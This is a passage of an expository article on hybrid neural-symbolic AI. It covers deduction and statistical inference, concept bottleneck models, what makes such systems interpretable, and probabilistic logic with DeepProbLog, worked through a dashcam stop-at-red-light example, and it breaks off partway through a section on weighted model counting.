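# Hybrid neural-symbolic representations: combining deduction and statistical inference in a form people can inspect

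## Deduction, statistical inference and two kinds of representation

A hybrid neural-symbolic representation stores knowledge in a computer in a form that supports both deduction, which derives what must follow from given statements, and statistical inference, which draws uncertain conclusions from data. The research field is called neural-symbolic or neurosymbolic AI. Neural networks learn from data and cope well with images and ordinary language, but they store what they have learned as long lists of numbers. Logical rules are short and readable, and a computer can apply them without error, but someone has to supply them. Researchers hope that with a hybrid, a person could follow the system's reasoning, find the step that went wrong and correct it.

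### Deduction

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, the premises "if a red light is showing, the car must stop" and "a red light is showing" entail "the car must stop". Validity depends only on the argument's form, so "if it is raining, the car gets wet" and "it is raining" entail "the car gets wet" in the same way.

The guarantee holds on condition that the premises are true, and in practice they are often uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out how far the doubt can spread. Write U for the uncertainty of a statement, meaning 1 minus its probability. For any valid argument,

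U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

If three premises of a valid argument each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion can have an uncertainty of up to 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11. With twenty premises, each 95% certain, the limit reaches 1, so the argument's validity no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability above zero. Some assignment of probabilities produces this worst case whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

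Classical logic has no way to treat a premise as 95% certain. A program that uses it must either accept the premise as true or leave it out. If the program accepts a false premise, it carries out every later step just as it would if the premise were true. This is the main sense in which rules are brittle.

### Statistical inference

Statistical inference covers both learning a general pattern from examples and using the pattern to judge a new case. In the textbook example of learning, an observer sees a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. The observations make the conclusion likely, but one black swan would refute it. A neural network can be trained on images x with correct labels y. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the average of log p(y | x), so that the network assigns high probability to the labels people recorded. To judge a new image, the network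 keeps its weights fixed and computes, for example, a probability of 0.9 that the image contains a red light.

Statistical inference can reasonably be expected to be accurate on average, over cases that resemble the training data. It doesn't guarantee that any individual answer is correct, and a pattern that fits the data well can still break well-known rules. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) attached logical requirements to a driving dataset and found that state-of-the-art vision models often violated them. The thesis *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that there were 243 constraints, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and that six models violated the constraints more than 90% of the time. The dataset has no constraint that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because real pedestrians sometimes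 cross elsewhere. Constraints of this kind have to hold without exception, or correct observations will be counted as errors.

Accuracy figures do not reveal the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a separate measure, the Rule Violation Score, and reports that two models with similar accuracy can differ significantly on it.

How often language models break rules depends heavily on the task. In *CCTU* (2026), a test in which models call external tools under complex constraints, every model committed violations in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a newer model, gpt-5.6-luna, had to recommend homes that met a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. It broke a limit in 1.76% of recommendations, compared with 66.6% for random picks. When the researchers applied the limits first,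 the rate was zero because that design makes violations impossible.

Some learned models hardly ever break simple rules, so frequent violations are no longer a good argument for deduction. A better argument is that deduction guarantees zero violations by design, while the 1.76% was measured on one set of listings and could be different on the next.

### One fact, stored two ways

A symbolic representation consists of discrete named elements combined according to explicit rules. A sub-symbolic representation consists of a network's activations or weights, which are numbers with no agreed meaning individually.

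Take the fact that aspirin acts on the product of a gene called PTGS1. A knowledge graph, which is a database of entities joined by named relations, stores it as one entry:

targets(aspirin, PTGS1)

An embedding stores the same fact as geometry. Each entity is a point and each relation is a displacement, and training moves the points until the displacement for "targets" leads from a drug to its gene. Real embeddings have many dimensions, but in a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, aspirin might lie at (0.2, 0.7) and "targets" might be (0.5, −0.3). Their sum, (0.7, 0.4), is where PTGS1 lies.

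Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, compare what the two forms allow. On the graph, a program can apply a rule by matching names:

targets(D, G) ∧ associates(G, S) → treats(D, S)

In words, if drug D targets gene G and gene G is associated with symptom S, then D is likely to treat S. Anyone can read the entry about aspirin, and deleting it removes only that fact. The embedding has no separate entry for the fact, so removing it means moving aspirin's point, which also changes aspirin's position relative to everything else. However, distances in the embedding suggest relations that nobody entered, since a drug whose point lies close to aspirin's probably acts on similar genes.

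A rule written in symbols can still be uncertain. The program AnyBURL learned the rule above from patterns in a biomedical graph, and the rule's conclusion is only likely. The choice between symbols and numbers is therefore separate from the choice between deduction and statistics, although logic usually goes with symbols and learning with numbers. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) calls the two kinds of storage localist, where a concept has its own identifier, and distributed, where a concept is a vector of continuous values. Neural networks can be designed to be localist, but standard training spreads knowledge diffusely, according to the survey *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, and in general one cannot easily point to a few nodes that hold a particular piece of it.

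One proposed explanation for why single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the evidence for this. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: red lights, pedestrians and rain. Training could place them 120 degrees apart in the plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three features would then affect the first neuron, and a value of −0.5 there could come from a pedestrian or from rain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites repeated findings of neurons that respond to several concepts, but cautions that they do not prove that superposition is the cause. Whatever the cause, a person can learn very little from a single neuron or weight.

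### The dashcam example

Rules, in turn, are hard to apply directly to raw data. A camera image of 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 2,764,800 numbers, and the rule "stop at a red light" is not stated in terms of any of them. To apply it directly, someone would have to define a red light in pixel values, covering every distance, angle and kind of weather while excluding brake lamps and red awnings. As Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, nobody can write such a definition in practice. People instead state rules over concepts, which are named intermediate variables such as "red light", and have a network learn how the concepts depend on pixels.

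Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task. A dashcam image enters a neural network, the concept extractor, which outputs a probability for each concept. For one image the outputs are

p(red light | image) = 0.9

p(pedestrian | image) = 0.2

These go to the inference layer, the part that applies rules to concepts to reach an answer. It holds a single rule:

stop ⇔ (red light ∨ pedestrian)

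The sign ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "if and only if". This toy rule is small enough to work through by hand, since two concepts, each present or absent, give only four combinations. The car must stop in three of them and may go only when both concepts are absent. Because of the "only if", the rule also forbids stopping for any other reason, such as a stop sign or an ambulance.

If the system assigns 0.9 to a red light, it will very probably stop. How it combines 0.9 and 0.2 depends on the inference layer, since some layers compute probabilities and others compute degrees of truth.

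The extractor performs statistical inference in both senses. It learned its weights from training data, and it computed the figure of 0.9 for a new image. The step from concepts to action is deduction. The training data usually label only the correct action, not the concepts, so an output named "red light" may not track red lights.

### Shared representation or pipeline

The quickest way to build this system is to write two programs. A vision program rounds 0.9 up to "true" and 0.2 down to "false", then passes both values to a rule program, which returns "stop". This is a pipeline. Chiatti and colleagues describe many industrial AI products similarly, as neural components joined by procedural "glue code".

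Such products work, but the rule program receives the same input whether the network's figure was 0.9 or 0.51, so the network's uncertainty is lost. Rounding also hinders training, which depends on computing how a small change in each weight would change the final error. After rounding, a small change in 0.9 has no effect on that error. Chiatti and colleagues make the same complaint about glue code, because the knowledge in it is excluded from this kind of learning.

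In a hybrid representation, deduction and statistical inference operate on the same objects. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, give this idea a mathematical form. Their shared objects are interpretations. An interpretation ω assigns a value to every symbol, for example "red light true, pedestrian false". A logic function l(φ, ω) picks out the interpretations that satisfy a formula φ and is zero for the rest. A belief function b(φ, ω), which usually comes from a neural network, gives each interpretation a weight. Inference multiplies the two and adds up the results:

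F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all interpretations ω

With infinitely many interpretations, an integral replaces the sum. In the dashcam case, the extractor assigns a degree of belief to each of the four combinations of concepts, and the rule selects the combinations that fit a given action. Because these values aren't rounded, a small change in the extractor's weights produces a small change in F, so training can use a wrong action to correct the extractor through the rule.

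De Smet and De Raedt list 26 existing systems that fit their definition. They concede that the definition includes systems whose symbolic part has no strictly logical meaning, which reopens the debate over what counts as symbolic.

A rule can also influence what a network learns without being turned into a smooth function. In abductive learning, another method that Marconato and colleagues describe, a program looks for the concept values closest to the network's guess that would give the correct action under the rule, and the network then trains on those values. This method looks like a pipeline by the test of rounding but not by the test of learning.

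The boundary is disputed, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* uses "hybrid" for a system of separate components running side by side and "integrated" for a single network that processes symbols. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, likewise calls a system hybrid when its solver is separate from its network, which is nearly the opposite of a shared representation. *Effective Integration of Symbolic and Connectionist Approaches through a Hybrid Representation* (2019) is closer to the sense intended here, since it uses one description to cover both kinds of knowledge and the links between them.

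Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the field. Chiatti and colleagues include language models that call outside programs. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, require that symbolic structures with defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference, and treat plain tool calling as adjacent to the field. In Logic-LM, a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate solver derives the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) classes this system as neurosymbolic integration, and it would also meet Mättas and colleagues' requirement because the solver executes a formal object. It is still a pipeline in the sense above, since the solver receives a formula with no probabilities attached. Such separation is common. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of work on language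 models, finds it in two of the three lines of research it covers and calls closer integration a "holy-grail problem".

Closer integration does not obviously make a system easier to inspect. Chen built one system of each type: a network in which each neuron learns to act as one of 16 logic gates, and a language model that writes premises for a separate solver. Each gate is readable, but the network as a whole gets harder to follow as it grows, and Chen judges the solver's chain of reasoning more interpretable. However, the solver system scored only 54.5% on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, against 60.6% for a small language model, Llama2-7B, reasoning in ordinary language. Chen attributes the lower score to the translation into logic. Chen's comparison of the two types rests on one system of each and no common benchmark. The solver's reasoning is also only partly informative, because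 what led the language model to its premises stays hidden in its weights.

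## What a person can inspect in a hybrid system

Chen's solver system is readable in one part and opaque in another, so "hybrids are more interpretable" is too coarse a claim to test. It bundles together at least four claims, and a system can satisfy some while failing others:

1. A person can read the system's intermediate states.
2. A person can trace the derivation from those states to the answer.
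3. Changing a concept changes the answer in a predictable way.
4. When the answer is wrong, a person can tell whether perception or a rule was at fault.

### A wrong stop

Suppose the dashcam car stops on a clear road. There is no traffic light and no pedestrian, only a shop with a red awning. The log shows 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".

An engineer can read these two numbers, look at the image and see that 0.9 is badly wrong, but could not learn this from the raw pixel values. This works only if the output named "red light" normally responds to red lights, and Marconato and colleagues stress that interpretability depends on this condition.

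If a car's system wrongly accepts "red light" as true, it can derive "red light ∨ pedestrian" and conclude that the car must stop. Checking the logic won't reveal the error, because every step is valid and only the premise is false. *CPUNeSy* (2026) checks premises separately from the logic. Source statements must pass a gate before the symbolic part can use them, and the system records which statements each conclusion depends on. An engineer who finds a false premise can then look up every conclusion that depends on it.

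Next, the engineer sets "red light" to 0 and leaves "pedestrian" at 0.2. Under the rule, only a pedestrian could now justify stopping, so the engineer predicts that the car will go. In this system the prediction must be correct, because the image affects the action only through the two concepts.

To find the source of the error, the engineer replaces both network outputs with the true labels and runs the same rule again. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) formally defines the two runs as "evaluation semantics", which uses the network's outputs, and "ground truth semantics", which uses true labels from an outside source. Here the true labels are "no red light, no pedestrian", and the rule correctly returns "go", so the error was in perception. If the light had been red while a police officer waved cars through, the rule would have returned "stop" even with the true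 labels. The error would then be in the rule, which has no exception for police officers.

The same test can expose errors even when the system's answer is correct. Suppose the car rightly stops for an ambulance, but only because the extractor mistook the ambulance's lamps for a red light. With the true labels, the rule returns "go", so the rule is wrong too. The two errors cancel, and an engineer who reviews only wrong answers will miss both.

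Translating a language model's reasoning into logic adds a third possible source of error. *SymDiag* (2026) handles this by encoding each written step twice, by separate routes, in the logic programming language Prolog. Quick checks, such as looking for immediate contradictions, help to show whether an apparent failure comes from the encoding or from the reasoning. The program then labels the failing step and indicates whether to patch that step alone or rewrite the reasoning around it.

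### Concept bottleneck models

The dashcam system resembles a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived from earlier work. Such a model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into concepts and f turns the concepts into the answer ŷ. The answer depends on the input entirely through the concepts. In the dashcam system f is a rule that someone wrote. Koh and colleagues had the model learn f from data.

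"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests the design on two tasks. One is grading knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and the other is identifying 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for a standard network. It reduced accuracy slightly on the birds, where the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network.

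Correcting concepts often reduced the error substantially. For example, replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values cut it from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so this only simulates an expert's corrections and doesn't show how well a radiologist would do with the model.

But the corrections did not always work, and their effect depended on how the model learned f. An "independent" model learns f from true concept values, while a "joint" model learns f and g together, with a weight λ on getting the concepts right. Correcting all ten concepts helped the independent model more than the joint one. In a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01, putting in the true concepts slightly increased the error. Replacing f with a simpler linear function also made corrections less effective, although accuracy beforehand was similar, and Koh and colleagues could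 not explain why.

I think these failures show the main advantage of a written rule, which is that it fixes how the concepts combine before anyone intervenes. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a generic network's output need not be consistent with the meaning of its inputs. If 0.7 and 0.2 are the probabilities of two independent events, the probability of both is 0.14, but a network can learn to output something else.

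Another problem arises when the list of concepts is incomplete. Designers can add a side channel that carries information directly from x to the answer, which may restore accuracy. However, the side channel may also carry information about the concept a person is trying to change, so Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then intervene on that concept alone.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* describes a language model with about 8 billion parameters that splits its internal vectors into about 33,000 concepts learned with human supervision, about 100,000 learned without it, and a residual for whatever remains. Every prediction decomposes exactly into contributions from individual concepts.

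Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether a person could use the supervised concepts to correct mistakes. The model read patient descriptions written by a physician and had to notice the dangerous ones. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of danger. Setting them to zero fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting them to high values typical of successful detections fixed 19 and broke 24. Setting random concepts to zero fixed 26 and broke 29, so the named concepts worked no better than random ones.

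Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and concluded that the concepts contributed almost nothing to the model's overall representation. The study covered one model on one task, and it used a keyword search, a crude measure, to decide whether each reply had noticed the danger. Still, it is a clear case where people could read the concepts, and even get an exact breakdown of each prediction, but could not usefully control the model.

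### When and where readable states appear

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes readable states and working interventions a requirement on a model's architecture. A model has generative interpretability if its inference pass exposes intermediate checkpoints that are

- semantically meaningful to humans natively, so that no separate tool has to discover what they mean, and
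- causally intervenable by construction, so that changing a checkpoint necessarily affects the computation after it.

An inference pass is the computation of one unit of output. In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request. The refund amount is a checkpoint that a person or program can inspect and change before the company pays.

Yang compares approaches along two axes: when a readable state becomes available, and where in the computation it sits.

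| Approach | When | Where | Yang's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box models, such as decision trees | Before inference | Throughout the model | Too restrictive for a large language model |
| Concept bottleneck models | During inference | One layer inside the model | One cross-section of a computation with many steps |
| Written chains of thought | During inference | Input and output only | The written steps do not faithfully reflect the computation |
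| After-the-fact tools, such as probes | After inference | Outside the model | Too late to stop a harmful output |
| Neural-symbolic models | During inference | Several points inside the model | Existing ones mostly cover narrow tasks |

The reservation about white-box models comes from superposition. Yang argues that if every direction in a network's activations had to carry a single readable meaning, the number of concepts the network could hold would fall from exponential to linear in the number of dimensions. Generative interpretability therefore requires readable states only at certain points, without constraining the rest of the network.

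Whether written chains of thought count as intermediate states is more debatable. Yang counts each new token a language model generates, roughly a word or part of a word, as a separate inference pass. By that definition, a written step is the output of earlier passes, and a reviewer can reject it but can't locate the computation that produced it. If one pass covered the whole answer, the same steps would be intermediate states, which a person could edit before the model continued. Lack of faithfulness is the better objection because it applies under either definition. If a step doesn't describe what the model is computing, edits to it are unreliable.

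After-the-fact tools may describe the model only approximately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that extracted rules often summarize a network's behaviour without describing its internal computation. Koh and colleagues measured a similar gap for concepts by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a finished network's activations as input, to recover the bird attributes. The probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the concepts in a bottleneck model.

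The evidence does not favour built-in concepts for correcting errors, however. Basu and colleagues also tested after-the-fact tools on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 internal features associated with danger, but changing the top 20 altered no outputs. Another method added a fixed vector to the model's activations. At high strength, it fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke only 4 of 65 correct detections. Most misses remained, but the balance of corrections to new errors was much better than with the concept changes in Steerling-8B. The two models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

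Most of the information in Steerling-8B did not depend on the named concepts. Yang cites this study as evidence that a single checkpoint is not enough, but I think the problem is that information could bypass the concepts. Adding more checkpoints wouldn't help if information could bypass those too. The dashcam system has just one layer of concepts, yet intervention works perfectly because there is no bypass.

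Several checkpoints help locate an error in a longer computation. Yang's model case is NLProlog, which answers by assembling a proof, so a person can check each step. Within each step, a network scores how similar two pieces of text are, and that scoring remains opaque. Yang's paper argues for a type of design and reports no experiments, so it is still unclear whether such checkpoints would work in a large language model.

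### Explanation and guidance

Neither axis covers the *form* of what a person reads. Chiatti and colleagues classify systems by form, along a spectrum they call interfacing. It has five positions:

1. Pure embeddings, which capture statistical patterns well but give a person little to inspect.
2. Weakly structured representations, such as attention patterns or groups of neurons, with some organization but no defined meaning.
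3. Mixed representations, such as graphs and causal models. Chiatti and colleagues place natural language here too, since it has syntax and semantics but also conveys things like emotion.
4. Structured symbolic representations, such as logic programs, annotated code and structured data formats.
5. Pure symbolic representations with an unambiguous formal meaning, which people often have to specify fully by hand.

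A system has to explain its work to the user and accept the user's guidance, and it can be good at one and poor at the other. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, accepts new lemmas from a user and produces proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, but it can't explain why it tried a particular lemma. A mathematician can therefore be certain that a proof is correct without learning how the system found it.

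In the dashcam system, guidance looks easy. To add the missing exception for police officers, an engineer can write

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬officer waving))

where ¬ means "not". The trouble is that the extractor has no output called "officer waving", so someone also has to train one. Rearranging existing concepts is cheap, but adding a new one brings back the whole problem of perception. Chiatti and colleagues note a more general trade-off: highly symbolic interfaces can make learning less efficient, partly because someone has to formalize the knowledge and connect it to the network.

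### Where the explanation stops

Marra and colleagues consider neural-symbolic models typically interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols compatible meanings.

The first condition is easy to violate. Marra and colleagues highlight solvers that reason over millions of variables, which no person could do. Even a 5,000-step derivation would take a person almost 14 hours to read at ten seconds per step. A program can check such a derivation, and a person can inspect any single step, but neither amounts to understanding why the conclusion follows.

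Some hybrid systems have no derivation to inspect at all, because they use the rules only during training, as a penalty on outputs that break them. Semantic loss is the best-known example. Suppose the dashcam network is trained this way and outputs "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" side by side. The three outputs may usually agree with the rule, but the system doesn't use the rule when it answers, so setting "red light" to 0 doesn't change "stop". A wrong answer can't be traced to the rule or to the concepts, because neither produced it. A buyer who hears that a product "uses logical rules" should ask whether it uses them at inference.

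Even when both conditions hold, the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation, as Marra and colleagues put it, but does not show how the network produced its symbols. In the awning case, the engineer learns that the car stopped because of "red light", but not why an awning scored 0.9.

How much this matters depends on the standard. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) graded 191 studies by whether a person could read the representation linking network to logic and whether they could understand the decision process. They put 74 in the lowest class, 110 in the next and only 7 higher. Their standard is strict. COOL, a system in the lowest class, uses a network to extract concepts such as colour and shape, then applies explicit rules to them. Zhang and Sheng marked it down because a person can't tell from the network's weights how the concepts arise. The dashcam system would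 probably land in the same class, although it passes most of the tests above.

### Explaining the network's part

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, try to extend the explanation into the network. They build on abductive explanations. An abductive explanation of a decision is a minimal set of input features such that, if those features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever happens to the others. Their method works backwards in two stages:

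1. Find a minimal set of concept values that is enough to force the symbolic part's answer.
2. For each concept in that set, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to force the network's output.

In one example, the system compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. The leading 0 and the leading 1 are enough to explain this answer, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. The method therefore ignores the pixels of the other four digits. It then looks for the pixels that make the network classify the leading digits as 0 and 1.

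In a harder test, the system had to find the length of the shortest path from an actor to a flag in a maze of 25 cells while avoiding eight ghosts. On average, the explanations involved 18% of the cells and 16% of the pixels, and each took about eight minutes to compute. If those pixels stay fixed, the classifications behind the answer are guaranteed not to change. Paul and colleagues also applied SHAP, a popular method that estimates each input's contribution, to a purely neural solution. SHAP marked 70% of the pixels and gave no such guarantee.

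The hybrid system succeeded partly because it divided up the work. The network only had to classify one small cell at a time, so a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The purely neural solutions were too large for the verification software to explain in a reasonable time, and a network that interprets whole street scenes would presumably be too large as well. Users can instead explain the second stage with SHAP in about a second, but they lose the guarantee.

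The method also assumes that the network processes separate inputs independently. The dashcam system violates this assumption, since both concepts come from the same image. The method could still find pixels that are sufficient for "red light", and therefore for "stop", but it could not guarantee that all of them are necessary to the explanation.

If the pixels that led to the wrong stop all lay on the awning, the engineer would know that the awning had caused the extractor's error and could collect more pictures of awnings. The explanation would still not describe which features the network generally uses to identify a red light.

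### The vocabulary objection

Everything described so far requires names for the things that matter. Two names are enough for a toy car, but a general-purpose language model deals with medicine, contracts, jokes and almost everything else. Yang raises this as an objection to generative interpretability. Experts can write a symbolic vocabulary for a narrow field, but a universal one looks intractable. The standard example is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge in logical form. Yang says it has paused in recent years, unable to keep up with the rapid growth of information.

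Yang's reply is to build on the symbolic systems that many fields already have. Data-driven methods could align, merge and extend these systems until they cover as much as a language model does. Yang is working on this but reports no results. Merging is also difficult because two vocabularies can use the same name for different things. "Red light" might mean a traffic signal in one and any red lamp in another, and a merged system would need to distinguish the two.

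A more modest reply is that the vocabulary needn't cover everything. Yang distinguishes knowledge governed by exact rules, such as whether code has correct syntax, from knowledge that depends on degrees of similarity, such as whether two words are near-synonyms. Networks handle the second kind well without definitions. A company could then name only the quantities it needs to check, such as the refund amount. I find this convincing for a system with a known job, but less so for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance every quantity that will need checking.

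Language models can also supply the concepts. Marra and colleagues describe "label-free" bottleneck models, which use pretrained models to generate concepts and link them to internal representations without manual labels. A large vocabulary then takes much less work to build, but any errors in the pretrained model may carry over into the concepts.

Steerling-8B suggests that a large concept vocabulary is not enough by itself. The model has about 33,000 supervised concepts, but it still needed three times as many unsupervised ones and a residual to carry the information they leave out. Blocking that information may reduce the model's accuracy, but letting it through creates a side channel, so designers can no longer count on an intervention to work.

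## Giving logical formulas probabilities or degrees of truth

A concept vocabulary, small or large, does not settle how rules should use the numbers that come with the concepts. The dashcam network outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", but the rule

stop ⇔ (red light ∨ pedestrian)

only mentions statements that are true or false. A designer therefore has to choose what a number on a formula means. It can be a probability: the light is either red or not, and 0.9 is the chance that it is red. It can also be a degree of truth: a lamp whose colour lies between amber and red might be red to degree 0.5, even to someone who sees it perfectly clearly. Both kinds of number run from 0 to 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but they follow different arithmetic.

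Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, were an early way to put numbers on the rules themselves. Each rule i gets a weight wᵢ, and a possible state of the world has the probability

P(world) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

where nᵢ counts the cases in which that world satisfies rule i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule makes a world less likely instead of impossible. Suppose the only rule is "if a red light is showing, the car stops", with a weight of 2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, a car at a red light is 19 times as likely to stop as to go, so it stops with a probability of 95%. The weight is hard to read, however, because a second rule about stopping can change the 95% while the 2.94 stays the same. The original Markov logic networks also contained no neural network. Many later systems keep the rules exact and put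 the uncertainty on the concepts.

### Adding up the possible scenes

In probabilistic logic, the beliefs in De Smet and De Raedt's sum over interpretations are probabilities, so the sum gives the probability of an action. Marconato and colleagues write this, apart from a normalizing constant, as

p(y | x; K) = Σ 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} · p(c | x), summed over all concept assignments c

Here x is the image, y the action and K the rules. The factor 1{…} is 1 if c and y satisfy K, and 0 otherwise. The constant matters only if the rules allow several actions, or none, for some combination of concepts. The dashcam rule always allows exactly one action, so the constant is 1.

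| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92. It is quicker to subtract the last row from 1:

P(stop) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92

The same table also supports reasoning from the action back to the concepts. Suppose a human driver brakes, and the system takes it as given that "stop" was correct. The last row drops out, and

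P(red light | stop) = 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98

The probability of a pedestrian also rises, from 0.2 to 0.22. How an inspector should read these figures depends on where "stop" came from. If it came from outside the system, 0.98 is a better estimate of what is on the road. If the system derived "stop" itself, 0.98 only indicates which concept accounts for the conclusion. The figure would also be 0.98 for the red awning.

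Multiplying 0.9 by 0.2 assumes that the two concepts are independent given the image, and the result can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose a red shape is either a traffic light or a pedestrian in a red coat, with a probability of 0.5 each. The car must stop in both cases, so the correct probability of having to stop is 1, but assuming independence gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) keep the independence assumption in *DPNL*, as DeepProbLog-style systems commonly do, and mention neurosymbolic diffusion models as a recent method that represents dependencies between concepts.

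### Learning with the same formula

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable. Write r for the probability of a red light and q for that of a pedestrian. For an image labelled "stop", the log-likelihood is

log P(stop) = log(1 − (1 − r)(1 − q))

and its derivatives are

∂/∂r = (1 − q) / P(stop) = 0.8 / 0.92 ≈ 0.87

∂/∂q = (1 − r) / P(stop) = 0.1 / 0.92 ≈ 0.11

Training therefore raises both probabilities, with an effect eight times as strong on the probability of a red light. The label contained only the action, stopping, but the rule lets training use it to adjust the predictions about lights and pedestrians.

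The link with deduction is even closer than this. A network usually computes a probability from an unbounded score, using the sigmoid function. The derivative with respect to the score for "red light" is

P(red light | stop) − P(red light) ≈ 0.978 − 0.9 = 0.078

The training signal for a concept is the amount by which the answer changes that concept's probability. For "pedestrian" it is 0.217 − 0.2 = 0.017. A program that does the backward reasoning above has already computed the signal needed for learning.

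The correct label for the awning picture is "go", so the derivatives are −1/0.1 = −10 for the red light and −1/0.8 = −1.25 for the pedestrian. The confident mistake therefore gets a strong correction. "Stop" labels give a less dependable signal because they produce a larger increase for whichever concept already has the higher probability, so a picture of a pedestrian can mainly strengthen "red light". This is one way that training on actions alone attaches concepts to the wrong things.

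### DeepProbLog

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, which dates from 2018. It extends ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog, with neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, use the example of an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake, where one network watches a video and another reads a seismic sensor. The dashcam has the same structure. In similar notation, its program is

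```
nn(red_net, Image) :: red_light(Image).
nn(ped_net, Image) :: pedestrian(Image).
stop(Image) :- red_light(Image).
stop(Image) :- pedestrian(Image).
```

The first two lines connect the concepts to networks. The last two give separate ways of proving "stop", which amounts to an "or". Prolog counts anything it cannot prove as false, so the "only if" half of the rule also holds without being stated.

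To answer the query "stop", DeepProbLog searches for every proof of it and combines the proofs into one formula without variables. It then converts the formula into a circuit, fills in the networks' probabilities and computes the probability of "stop". Training propagates the error back through the circuit into the networks.

Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *Π-NeSy*, object that DeepProbLog allows uncertain facts but treats the rules as certain. A programmer can get round this by inventing a fact. For example, the third line could also require "the red-light rule applies", with a fixed probability of 0.95. The result is then

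P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) × 0.8 ≈ 0.88

This covers the occasional police officer who waves cars through, but only on average. The program still can't tell which pictures contain one.

Researchers usually test these systems on adding handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each training example is a pair of images labeled only with their sum. To calculate the probability that the sum is 3, DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of the pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Longer numbers test how well a system scales, because two N-digit numbers can have 10^(2N) combinations of digits.

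### Weighted model counting and circuits

Logicians call an assignment that makes a formula true a model of the formula, so adding up the probabilities of all its models is called weighted model counting. Fifty yes-or-no concepts give more than 10^15 possible assignments. Marconato and colleagues note that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Valentin and colleagues add that checking the rules on a single scene may take very little computation even when summing over all scenes is infeasible.

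Many practical formulas have enough structure to avoid the worst case. The standard method is to compile the formula into an arithmetic circuit, which is a network of additions and multiplications. It would be convenient to replace "or" with + directly, but 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, because the scene with both a red light and a pedestrian counts twice. A compiler first rewrites the formula as

red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian)

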